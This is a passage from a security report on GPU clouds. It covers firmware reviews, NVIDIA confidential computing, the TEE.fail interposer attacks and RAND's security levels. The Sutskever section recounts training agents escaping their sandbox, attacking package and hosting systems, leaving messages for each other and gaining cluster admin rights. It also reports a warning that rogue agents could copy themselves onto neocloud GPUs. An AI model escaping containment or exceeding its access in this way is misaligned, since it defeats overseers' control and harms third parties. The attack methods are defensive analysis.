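The public result is a short, signed file that software can read. It identifies the manufacturer, the device and the exact firmware by its hash, and gives a severity score for each finding. A buyer could use it like this:

1. List every device in the server that has firmware, with its version.
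2. Find each device's report in OCP's public repository, which sorts them by manufacturer, year and product.
3. Check that an approved reviewer signed the report, then read its scope and any open findings.
4. Calculate the hash of the firmware file and compare it with the one in the report. A mismatch means that the report covers different firmware.
5. Ask the running device for signed measurements and compare them with approved values.

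Step 5 is necessary because a clean file on the provider's update server doesn't prove that the device is running it. Keysight's *OCP S.A.F.E. Security Evaluation* explains that the program is moving from file hashes towards measurements of running firmware, which should make steps 4 and 5 easier to combine.

An exact hash also complicates urgent patches, because any fix changes the hash and leaves the patched firmware without a matching report until someone reviews it. Reviewing only the changes still takes time, though IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* estimates that it requires 75–90% less code-review effort than a first review. A neocloud should normally install a security fix at once, before the report is ready, because the old version has a known vulnerability despite its matching report.

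A report with no findings doesn't prove that the reviewer found none. Manufacturers may leave out problems that need more time to fix, typically for up to 90 days, and may choose not to publish the report at all. IOActive says manufacturers can still share the withheld findings confidentially with their cloud customers. A hyperscaler is more likely than a small neocloud to receive these findings, so a neocloud should ask for them in the purchase contract.

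### What the published reports cover

Five reviews that companies have publicised show the range of coverage:

- AMI's Aptio Community Edition, the start-up firmware for servers, in October 2024.
- AMI's MegaRAC Community Edition, for BMCs, in December 2024.
- SK hynix's PE9x10 drive, in 2023.
- Virtium's StorFly-HS boot drive.
- Caliptra itself, in 2023.

None of these five covers a GPU or a network card, which handle most of the movement of weights on an AI server. A buyer should look first for reports on those devices, and ask NVIDIA or the server maker for any it can't find.

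The MegaRAC report is an example of how narrow an endorsement can be. It covers the Community Editions, which AMI (2025) describes as part of its open-source work. AMI also sells other versions, SP-X and OneTree. The report doesn't establish that those versions are secure, and a buyer can't use it to rule out flaws like the MegaRAC login bypass, which became public three months later.

Since October 2025, Microsoft has required a Scope 1 S.A.F.E. review at least every 12 months for most third-party start-up code that it signs, including the small programs on plug-in cards. Many servers rely on Microsoft's signature during secure boot, so neoclouds benefit from this rule without negotiating anything. However, the rule doesn't cover all of a card's firmware, and the manufacturer doesn't have to publish the report.

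### Replaceable control boards and drive keys

OCP's standard for control boards, DC-SCM, puts the BMC and security chips on a removable card instead of the motherboard. Microsoft's Hydra also sits on a separate control module. Supermicro sells an eight-GPU B300 server with DC-SCM support, so ordinary buyers can get this design too.

In principle, a neocloud could use the same control card in servers from several makers and have fewer BMC versions to patch. But the card's firmware has to work with each motherboard's sensors and power controls, so the server makers would have to cooperate. A standard connector also doesn't give the neocloud the right to sign the firmware. It should ask for that right, or at least for proof that the maker supports the same card across several servers.

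L.O.C.K. is a key-management system for self-encrypting drives. Google, Kioxia, Microsoft, Samsung and Solidigm contributed an early version in 2024 (Stenfort, 2025, *OCP Storage Project Update*). Without L.O.C.K., a cloud company that erases a drive by destroying its key has to trust the drive's firmware.

L.O.C.K. uses Caliptra to create, protect and destroy the keys, and lets operators verify the keys' state, according to ICMC's *Adams Bridge ML-KEM Integration for Post-Quantum OCP LOCK in Caliptra* (2026). This would give the next tenant better evidence that an earlier checkpoint is unreadable. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* lists L.O.C.K. as new in version 2.1, so a drive that complies with Caliptra 2.0 may not have it.

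### What neoclouds do with these programs

OCP helps small operators most with buying parts. A neocloud can benefit from reviews that Microsoft's purchasing power helped bring about, without employing anyone who can read GPU firmware. Running the checks is still its own job. The DGX B300 has 8 GPUs, 2 main processors, 1 server BMC, 8 cluster network cards, 2 BlueField cards and 10 drives, or

8 + 2 + 1 + 8 + 2 + 10 = 31

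devices to verify. A cluster of 1,000 such servers has 31,000. The neocloud needs software to collect the evidence, an up-to-date list of approved measurements for every part, and a rule that keeps a server away from tenants if a check fails. Hyperscalers have teams that already do this for their own hardware.

Neoclouds show little sign of using these programs this way. Lambda's security overviews, Crusoe's accounts of its provisioning system and Nebius's account of its servers don't describe S.A.F.E. or Caliptra checks, and CoreWeave doesn't explain its BlueField firmware checks. Any of the four may do more than it discloses, and a customer can find out by asking for a S.A.F.E. report and a signed measurement for one of the servers it uses.

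Neoclouds also seem to do little of the security design work. For the October 2026 OCP summit, CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed Caliptra-related talks with speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Oracle, among others, but none from CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe or Nebius. The speaker list is weak evidence about what neoclouds use, since a company can adopt a standard without helping to write it. But companies that help write the standards can put their own needs first.

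One of the listed talks, by engineers from Google and AMD, covers a specification that would let operators and tenants install their own identity certificates on a device. The device would prove that the new key belongs to it and report the firmware it was running at the time. A lab that rents bare metal could then recognise its machines' chips without relying entirely on certificates from the manufacturer or the neocloud. Early adopters can already use the method through manufacturers' own extensions to SPDM, the standard protocol that devices use to report their identity and measurements. OCP expects the next version of SPDM to include the method. A lab could then reasonably require support for it in a large rental contract.

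## Confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs

Even if a neocloud fixes its BMC firmware, locks its BlueField cards and removes most staff logins, a few of its people will still be able to reach a running server. Confidential computing is the one protection it can buy that aims to keep out the neocloud itself. AWS also uses the term for its no-login design, but here it means only protections built into the processor and GPU.

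The customer still has to trust Intel or AMD for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPU. For a lab that rents from a neocloud, this is usually a good trade, since those companies don't run the server.

### From a protected virtual machine to readable weights

NVIDIA's GPUs can't do this alone. In the standard arrangement, the server's processor must support Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which run a virtual machine in encrypted memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, outline how the parts start up. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out more of the detail by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and H100 GPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* covers the release of keys. Together they give roughly this sequence:

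1. The operator switches on the GPU's confidential mode, which takes effect when the GPU next resets.
2. As the GPU restarts, small processors inside it check NVIDIA's signatures on the firmware, set aside a protected region of GPU memory and put the GPU's controls behind a firewall.
3. The provider's hypervisor starts the tenant's virtual machine and assigns the GPU to it. The main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a temporary key that the hypervisor never has.
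4. NVIDIA's driver, inside the virtual machine, agrees on secret session keys with the GPU's firmware. They use these keys to encrypt what they send each other over PCIe.
5. The main processor signs a measurement of the virtual machine. The GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings, using a key that leads back to a secret in its fuses.
6. A verification service, such as the one NVIDIA runs, compares both reports with known good values.
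7. If everything matches, the lab sends the key that decrypts the weights into the virtual machine.
8. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them on arrival.

Until step 7, the provider has only an encrypted file. The lab should run the key server itself, somewhere the provider can't reach.

According to Gu and colleagues, the design assumes an attacker who controls the BIOS, the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the BMC, and who may try to install different firmware on the GPU. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the BMC from every path to tenant data and gives it only basic health readings. The main processor also keeps other devices, such as a BlueField card, out of the virtual machine's private memory.

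An intruder who breaks into the virtual machine can still read everything in it, so a lab still needs to limit outgoing traffic. Outsiders also can't fully check the design because most of the GPU's security firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues had to infer from NVIDIA's patents what some parts do. They reported security findings to NVIDIA. They tested only one H100 at a time.

### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

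The memory of the GPUs that labs use for large models is very probably not encrypted. This memory, called HBM, is in the same package as the GPU chip. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that on Hopper and Blackwell, NVIDIA's two previous generations, the hardware controls who may read HBM, but the weights there are in plaintext. Encrypting them would slow down every memory access. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, also describe HBM as unencrypted.

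Two other papers disagree. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Blackwell encrypts HBM, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. But no Blackwell GPU in confidential mode was available to test for the first paper, and the second measured only speed.

The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU with its memory outside the package, is an exception. NVIDIA encrypts the traffic between that chip and its memory (NVIDIA, 2025).

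Plaintext in HBM is probably an acceptable risk. To read it directly, a thief would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which would quite likely destroy the GPU. The server's ordinary memory modules are much easier to reach.

### Three generations of GPU

A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink. On Hopper, a virtual machine can use all eight GPUs of a server in a mode called Protected PCIe, but this mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a physical attacker could read this traffic, but the equipment is hard to get and the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board.

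Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs. In August 2025, NVIDIA still limited confidential mode on the B200 to one GPU per virtual machine, but by June 2026 outsiders were measuring eight-GPU servers in this mode. Blackwell's trusted hardware also no longer includes the switches between the GPUs, so the switches can't add up partial results for the GPUs, which reduces speed somewhat.

Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected group to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

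### What it costs in speed

Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed. The delays come from sending data or commands across an encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid found that on a single B200, each command from the main processor takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which adds

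185 × 12 = 2,220 microseconds,

or 2.2 milliseconds. The step normally took 4.5 milliseconds, so it became about half as long again.

Most of this delay is avoidable. Software can record a series of commands once and replay them with a single command. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. Having a separate thread wait for each finished word also helps, because the main program can then prepare the next step.

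With such changes, Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of about 3% on eight B200s running a 229-billion-parameter model, and 1.5% on four. The loss rose to 14% when answers were short, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Its own B300 results show losses of 1% to 7.5%.

Verma and Drean got much worse results from standard vLLM. On eight B300s, confidential computing increased the delay between words by 118% with one request at a time and by 49% with 32 requests and long prompts. Software adapted by NVIDIA cut the overhead to about 1% in the best case. A lab that writes its own inference software can probably get close to the low figures, but one that installs a standard package may not.

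Loading is slower too. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s into each GPU, so a one-terabyte model spread over eight GPUs would take at least

10¹² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰) = 12.5 seconds.

This hardly matters for a server that then runs for weeks.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one protected group | 1, or 8 in Protected PCIe mode | Up to 8 | 72 |
| NVLink encryption | No | Yes | Yes |
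| Slowdown, running a model | About 1% for a large model on one H200; about 14% on busy servers with standard software | About 1–8% with adapted software, rising to about 14% when answers are short; 25–30% on busy servers with standard software, and more on quiet ones | NVIDIA claims near-unencrypted speed |
| Slowdown, training on one server | 18–32% (H200) | 10–13% (B200, 16-bit arithmetic); 21–30% (B300) | No figure from NVIDIA's product page |

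Everyone who produced these measurements has a commercial interest in the technology. NVIDIA makes the GPUs, Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference, and Asad and Grunseid are at Confidential.ai. Tinfoil reported unflattering results, which is somewhat reassuring, but a lab should test its own model before using any of these measurements to plan capacity.

### Large training runs

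Training on one server works, with the performance losses shown in the table. Verma and Drean found the smaller losses when they trained all of a model's weights and the larger ones when they used LoRA, which trains only a small add-on and leaves the GPUs with less work between messages.

Current confidential computing is poorly suited to frontier training runs, which need thousands of GPUs in many servers. Such clusters use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the main processor. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks it. The data must instead go from the GPU to its main processor, across the network to another main processor, and then to the other GPU, with encryption at each end.

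A DGX B300 has one cluster network card per GPU, and each card can carry 800 Gb/s, or 100 GB/s. If the encrypted path into a GPU carries about 10 GB/s, as on the B200, GPUs in different servers can exchange data at no more than a tenth of the normal rate. That would leave expensive GPUs idle for much of the run.

The planned solution is a standard called TDISP, which lets a protected virtual machine accept a GPU or network card as trusted, so that the two can exchange encrypted data directly. The processor, the GPU and the network card all have to support it. Asad and Grunseid write that this support was not yet shipping for their system. Vera Rubin reduces the problem by putting 72 GPUs in one protected group, but a large run still has to send data between racks. A lab should ask NVIDIA whether GPUDirect RDMA works there in confidential mode.

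For now, confidential computing is practical mainly for inference and for training that fits on one server or rack. Protecting inference is still valuable because inference servers hold the complete weights. During larger training runs, the lab has to rely on other protections.

### Bare metal

Frontier labs generally rent bare metal, which has no provider hypervisor to start a protected virtual machine. On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, a version of its confidential computing for these labs. It is for dedicated servers at cloud companies, neoclouds and businesses, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

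In this version, the lab controls the host and all the software on it. NVIDIA places the infrastructure owner outside the trust boundary, but the lab's host software and administrators inside it. This version therefore doesn't protect the lab from a dishonest administrator of its own, whereas a protected virtual machine could. Most labs would probably accept this, because they already control access to their own systems.

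The product is about six weeks old, so outsiders have had little time to test it. A customer should ask which GPUs and processors it supports, how the lab can verify the host's firmware, and whether it lifts the restriction on GPUDirect RDMA.

### Where customers can rent it

*Confidential LLM Inference* found in September 2025 that only Azure and Google Cloud sold confidential H100s for production use, and that no cloud company offered confidential Blackwell GPUs. Google has since added confidential virtual machines with the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU, which were in preview in July 2026, according to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026). For its largest models, though, a lab would want B200s or B300s. Apple's Private Cloud Compute also uses NVIDIA's confidential mode at Google, but under a separate arrangement.

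It is less clear whether the four neoclouds offer confidential computing. NVIDIA promotes Confidential Bare Metal for neoclouds, but its product description doesn't name any of the four. The omission is only weak evidence that they don't offer it, since a neocloud may offer it privately to a large customer.

| Provider | Evidence of sale | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | H100 virtual machines | Already available |
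| Google Cloud | H100 virtual machines; RTX PRO 6000 in preview | Already available on those GPUs |
| AWS | Not among the sellers of confidential H100s in September 2025 | Relies on Nitro instead |
| CoreWeave | Not confirmed | Confidential Bare Metal |
| Lambda | Not confirmed | Confidential Bare Metal for its dedicated clusters |
| Crusoe | Not confirmed | Support in its virtual machine software |
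| Nebius | Not confirmed | Support in its virtual machine software |

A neocloud doesn't need custom hardware for confidential computing. Supermicro sells eight-GPU B300 servers and 72-GPU GB300 racks that support it, according to its *Secure AI*. Corvex, a smaller GPU cloud, announced in March 2026 that its confidential computing on B200 servers was ready for production, with encrypted traffic between the GPUs, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*. If Corvex can do this, the four larger companies should be able to do so too. The harder part is probably the software, since each company has to fit confidential mode into its own systems for preparing and repairing servers.

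### The 2025 attacks on server memory

A processor has to encrypt and decrypt its memory extremely fast, and Intel and AMD chose a method that saves time by always encrypting the same data in the same way. Write *P* for the data, *a* for its address in memory and *K* for the key. The encrypted version is

*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *P*),

so if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, *C* is the same both times. NVIDIA avoids this on the PCIe link by including a counter that changes with every message. In the server's memory there is no such counter, and someone who can watch the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and sometimes work out what they are.

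Researchers published three practical attacks in 2025. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that goes between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Servers | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Third-generation Intel Xeons with DDR4 memory | An interposer that records memory traffic | The contents of some encrypted memory |
| Battering RAM | Includes the same Xeons | A low-cost interposer that redirects memory addresses | Secrets from protected memory |
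| TEE.fail | Newer Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | An interposer that records memory traffic, for under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and other keys from AMD machines |

TEE.fail is the attack most relevant to AI servers because it works on current processors. Intel (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6 as affected. Asad and Grunseid's B200 server had a Xeon 6.

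The attack also defeats GPU attestation, although the researchers did not extract any key from a GPU. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they used the stolen processor keys to run AI workloads without protection while still passing NVIDIA's checks. In the sequence above, the attacker would forge the processor's report in step 5. The lab would see nothing wrong in the reports and would send the key for its weights to a machine that the attacker can read.

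A stolen key could also come from a machine that the lab never rented. The lab can guard against this by accepting reports only from machines on a known list, much as Apple keeps a record of every Google machine in its service. The list doesn't help if the provider attacks one of the machines on it.

Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires the attacker to control the operating system's kernel. That would be a serious obstacle for someone who broke into the data center, but a provider that rents out virtual machines already controls the host's kernel. On bare metal, the lab controls the kernel, but the provider could have extracted the machine's keys before handing it over.

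### A software attack in 2026

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that requires only software, not physical access. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor and extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Anyone with that secret can forge reports for the chip, including reports that its firmware is up to date.

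Milan is an older generation, and the result doesn't show that AMD's current chips have the same flaw. But a lab should refuse attestation from Milan servers, and from any other processor with a known break of this kind, even if the report looks valid.

### The manufacturers' replies

Intel has responded to all three memory attacks by saying that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix TEE.fail.

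A real fix would require new hardware. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), an earlier Intel technology for personal computers resisted these attacks by changing the encryption on every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. The paper concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

NVIDIA's position is harder to reconcile with the evidence. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur put "sophisticated" physical attacks out of scope but listed protection against "basic" ones among NVIDIA's goals, giving interposers on PCIe and DDR memory as an example. Two months later, TEE.fail carried out an interposer attack with less than $1,000 of equipment. NVIDIA can't meet this goal by itself, because Intel and AMD design the memory encryption and don't promise to stop interposers.

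### When the provider holds the building

Intel's reply is reasonable if someone trustworthy guards the server. A company guards the servers in its own data centre, but the provider or the provider's landlord guards a rented server, and the lab bought confidential computing to avoid depending on either.

Confidential computing still makes theft much harder. Without it, one employee with the right login could copy the weights from their desk in 80 seconds. Unless the software has a flaw to exploit, a thief now has to enter the building, take a particular server offline, fit a device inside it and restart it with altered software, which more people are likely to notice. This should stop nearly all opportunistic insiders, and outsiders who have stolen a password. It is much weaker against a dishonest provider, or a government that can order the provider or landlord to cooperate, because they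 can schedule the downtime and explain it as a repair.

Physical security therefore becomes more important when a lab uses confidential computing. Lambda's locked cage, with the customer's own badge reader and cameras, would protect against the step that the manufacturers exclude. If a server goes offline without explanation, the lab could also withhold its key until someone it trusts has looked inside. Neither measure protects against tampering before the server enters the cage, so the lab would also want its own people to inspect the memory slots on delivery.

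Vera Rubin may be different because its CPUs come from NVIDIA. The 2025 attacks were on Intel and AMD machines, so they don't show whether Vera is vulnerable. Before relying on Vera Rubin for protection against a provider, a lab should ask NVIDIA whether Vera's memory encryption produces different ciphertext each time a program writes the same data to the same address.

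## Whether equal protection must be built or can be bought

A neocloud can buy confidential computing, BlueField cards and independently reviewed firmware. Some people who study the problem think that matching the protection AWS gets from its own designs requires custom silicon. Others think the parts on sale are good enough and the main problem is that neoclouds fail to configure and patch them. Frontier labs tend to act on a third view, that tenants should design their setup so that they hardly have to trust the provider.

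### RAND's five security levels

Whether equal protection must be built or can be bought depends on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer can withstand. The report proposes 167 measures, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026).

Thiergart (2025) explains in *Security* that SL1 is enough against amateurs, SL3 against crime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 against a state that has made the developer a priority target. SL2 covers professional criminals looking for easy victims, and SL4 covers the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies.

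The top level is very demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of anything public and a budget of up to $1 billion.

No server can provide SL3 by itself, but a weak one can keep a developer from reaching it.

### The case for custom hardware

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with engineers from frontier labs. They argue that security features "must be designed into silicon before tapeout", when a chip's design goes to the factory. By the time a chip is on sale, buyers can no longer influence its design. For critical parts with an unacceptable supply-chain risk, they recommend custom development, in which the organisation keeps the source code, build scripts and tests.

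A company that designs its own parts has the firmware's source code, decides how the parts connect, and can repair them without waiting for a supplier.

Hyperscalers have an advantage in source code, but it is shrinking. OpenBMC and Caliptra are open source, and S.A.F.E. reviews give small buyers some of what hyperscalers learn from private audits. AWS depends on NVIDIA's closed firmware for its GPUs, just as CoreWeave does.

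Control over the connections is harder to buy, since a plug-in card like BlueField can't change the board's wiring. This is a reason to design the board, which is much cheaper than designing a chip. Nebius designs its own servers and could presumably put a purchased security chip between the flash and the processors.

A company that designs its own hardware can also repair firmware faster, since a fix for AMI's firmware has to pass through at least three companies. A neocloud can shorten that chain if it negotiates for the signing keys and has people who can use them. But designing the hardware doesn't guarantee fast repairs, as Supermicro's year of failed fixes showed.

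The draft standard therefore supports the claim that somebody has to build the protection into the chip, but that can be NVIDIA, which is a weaker conclusion than hyperscalers might like. The standard advises organisations to put their requirements into contracts with chip makers while the design is still open. A small neocloud has little influence over NVIDIA's plans, but a group of frontier labs, the ultimate customers for most of these GPUs, has much more.

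Custom designs have also hurt performance. In CEOInterviews' *Dylan Patel on NeoClouds*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says that the hyperscalers' networks suited storage traffic and reliability better than AI, and that their complexity slowed the hyperscalers down while neoclouds grew. AWS's latest cards seem to have closed the speed gap, but this took several generations of hardware.

### What building and buying cost

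Amazon bought Annapurna Labs for about $350 million, according to press reports in 2015. The purchase included early designs and a team that went on to produce Graviton and Trainium, so Nitro accounts for only part of the price. The price also excludes the yearly cost of the team. If a modest chip group has 200 engineers who each cost $400,000 a year, including stock and tools, it costs $80 million a year before the company manufactures anything.

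Buying is far cheaper for all but the largest fleets. Large customers negotiate their prices privately, so take round numbers: $3,000 for a BlueField-3 card and $450,000 for an eight-GPU server with two of them. The cards' share of the cost is

(2 × 3,000) ÷ 450,000 ≈ 1.3%.

If the cards cost twice as much and the server only $300,000, the share would still be just 4%. For power, allow 150 watts per card and 14 kilowatts for the server. The two cards then use

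300 ÷ 14,000 ≈ 2.1%

of the electricity.

At those prices, a neocloud that spent $350 million on a chip company to avoid buying the cards would need

350,000,000 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 58,000 servers

to break even, or about 467,000 GPUs. This leaves out the engineers' pay and the cost of making the replacement cards. Most neoclouds have far fewer GPUs than that. One with 1,000 servers would be paying $350,000 a server, not much less than the price of a second server.

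Many neoclouds have already bought BlueField-3 cards. Nanos and colleagues write that NVIDIA's reference design nearly requires them for the frontend network, so any provider that follows the design has one in each server.

A small neocloud that budgets only for hardware leaves out the larger cost, which is the engineers who run the cards. Ten good engineers at $400,000 each cost $4 million a year. Spread over 1,000 servers, that is $4,000 a server each year, or $16,000 over four years, compared with $6,000 for the cards. Spread over 50,000 servers, it is $80 a server each year. Hyperscalers therefore have an advantage of scale even when everyone buys the same parts.

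### The case for configuration and patching

Nanos and colleagues mostly blame ordinary mistakes. They advise providers to install current versions, allow "no single points of failure that expose all of your users", and patch with the same automated system they use to prepare new clusters. Their test results fit this view, since they needed only publicly known flaws and wrong settings to see other tenants' data.

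Hedgehog, which sells networking products, similarly calls manual network configuration "error-prone, difficult to audit, and slow". It profits if neoclouds agree, but the misconfigured InfiniBand keys are fair evidence for its claim.

Patching has also become more urgent. Nanos and colleagues argue that open-weight models now make it trivial to turn a public description of a flaw into a working attack. A provider that patches monthly leaves attackers several weeks to do this. Nanos and colleagues found no clear surge in newly reported flaws in the main software they test, such as NVIDIA's driver, Kubernetes and Docker, which surprised them because they expected AI to have caused one. The case for faster patching rests more on how quickly attackers can use known flaws than on how many new ones there are.

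This position's weakness is that it rests on tests by people using customer accounts and public exploits. Fixing everything they found would stop attackers of that kind, roughly SL1 and SL2, and hinder a crime syndicate. But even a perfectly configured neocloud could employ someone with root access to every host, or run altered firmware that reports the right version number. AWS's design addresses both risks.

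### Warnings from Ilya Sutskever and Patrick Wendell

Two prominent customers of the industry have publicly criticised neocloud security. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), posted that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity. He expects AI agents that escape their developers' control to seize a neocloud's GPUs and use them to multiply. He urged neoclouds to improve substantially and companies with strong security models to help them, according to MindStudio's summary, *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*.

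The background was an incident at OpenAI. Agents in training there broke out of their restricted environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nanos and colleagues reconstruct it:

1. In May 2026 an agent that wanted internet access attacked Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages to OpenAI's research systems. Later agents left each other messages there, and by 26 May they had internet access.
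2. From 9 July, agents uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face's dataset service. They obtained credentials from the machines that processed the files, and then ran their own code on them.
3. On 11 July they gained administrator rights over several of Hugging Face's clusters. Hugging Face had no rule on the affected cluster to reject containers with dangerous privileges.
4. Hugging Face contained the attack on 13 July. OpenAI detected the agents' escalation on 19 July and announced two days later that its models were responsible.

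OpenAI said the agents were trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. This account does not involve a BMC, a network card or server firmware. Nitro-style cards might have limited how far the agents could spread, but stricter software settings would have stopped them earlier. The incident is therefore better evidence for configuration and patching than for custom silicon. It also shows a risk for labs that plan to rely on their own software, since OpenAI's systems failed first.

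Sutskever's scenario differs from ordinary theft of weights because an agent trying to run copies of itself has to take its own weights from its developer and then find GPUs to run them on. A neocloud could be the victim at either stage. Limits on outgoing traffic help prevent the theft, while tenant isolation and control over idle servers help stop the copies from running. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, and say that defences against states also address much of this threat.

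In November, Patrick Wendell of Databricks complained of weak tenant isolation and of leading neoclouds that don't understand the basics of physical security in data centres, Prior reports. The second complaint is more worrying for a lab that relies on confidential computing, because processor makers leave protection against physical attacks to whoever guards the building. Wendell also complained that AI providers promise not to keep customers' data and then add features that undermine the promise. He advised customers to find out where their data goes and which layer is responsible for what.

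Neither warning included technical details, and no neocloud seems to have publicly responded to either. Breaches have continued. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list recent ones at Lightning AI and at Fireworks, where the breach also affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. They say neoclouds and inference providers have become targets.

Both speakers have commercial ties to the industry. NVIDIA invests in SSI and supplies its computing, and Alphabet, whose cloud competes with neoclouds, also invests in SSI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). But NVIDIA also put $2 billion into CoreWeave and announced a $2 billion investment in Nebius in 2026, so Sutskever's criticism hardly serves all his investors. Databricks is a Nebius customer, which gives Wendell a reason to praise Nebius,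 if that was the one provider he trusted.

### The case for trusting the provider less

Frontier labs that rent bare metal and limit the operator to read-only access are protecting themselves without waiting for neoclouds to improve. Confidential computing can restrict the operator further. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design for confidential inference that protects the model as well as users' data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that if weights are decrypted only inside the protected environment, stealing them "requires breaking the same protections that secure user queries". The paper calls this an important step for labs aiming for SL5.

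This is probably the best of the three approaches for a large lab that rents from neoclouds today. It protects against the provider's staff, which good configuration doesn't, and the lab can use the same safeguards at several providers. It suits small customers much less, because they would need their own people to run operating systems, key servers and attestation.

However, it is only a step towards SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that confidential computing was not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. Thiergart and colleagues write that memory isolation and code checks on NVIDIA's Blackwell depend on the main processor's protected environment rather than on the GPU. This makes attacks on the processor, such as TEE.fail, more serious.

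They also describe composition attacks, in which an attacker gets data out by combining operations that the system permits individually. Attestation doesn't help, since every program involved is approved.

### Hardware for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to protect itself even when the host is hostile. The weights would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt them only inside itself and encrypt them again before anything left. For this the chip needs:

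- its own root of trust and secure key storage, with attestation
- memory isolation that the chip controls, whatever the host's software does
- encrypted connections to other chips
- checks that only authorised code runs
- resistance to physical tampering, including for memory that holds readable data.

With Ascend-CC, a research design, the customer doesn't have to trust the main processor. A lab can also restrict its GPUs to a few large programs that it has checked for leaks, individually and in combination. This doesn't require the chip maker's cooperation, but it makes the lab's software more complicated.

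The rest of the draft goes well beyond what any of the clouds in this comparison normally rents out. The network that holds the weights has no connection to the outside world. Server racks have to weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of

10^(100 ÷ 10) = 10¹⁰

in power. The task force's main use case is a lab close to automating its own AI research, whose best model is worth more inside the company than on sale.

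Other proposals separate the weights further from ordinary computers. *AI Security Priorities* recommends a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the computing on them. It would have no general-purpose software and only a minimal interface. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes a more radical option, in which a manufacturer burns the weights permanently into a chip. There would be no file to copy, but every new version of the model would need new chips.

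RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) claims that companies could build an SL5 inference centre now with proven technologies. The design uses data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, and mathematical proof for the most important components. Its fixed software and limited connectivity would not suit an ordinary chatbot service, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and pilot projects.

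Supporters of custom hardware are therefore right about SL5, but AWS, Google and Microsoft don't offer SL5 protection on their standard GPU servers either. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would start with hardware. Its author, Omer Nevo, also worked on RAND's original report and is chief technology officer at the AI security company Irregular, which could benefit from such a programme.

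A standard for the middle levels would probably help neoclouds' customers sooner. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends starting from current best practice and adding stricter levels later, so that companies can show customers and insurers their current level of security. Work on this has begun. The agenda of a July 2026 NIST workshop included a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026).

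The table gives a rough judgement of what a rented server would need at each level, assuming the developer's own systems are equally well defended.

| Level | Attacker | What the rented server needs |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Current software and correct settings |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy victims | The same, with prompt patching and a closed management network |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A no-login design such as Nitro, or bare metal with the tenant's own keys and, where possible, confidential computing |
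| SL4 | Ordinary operations of capable states | All of the above where available, strict physical security and a hard limit on outgoing traffic; little public testing at this level |
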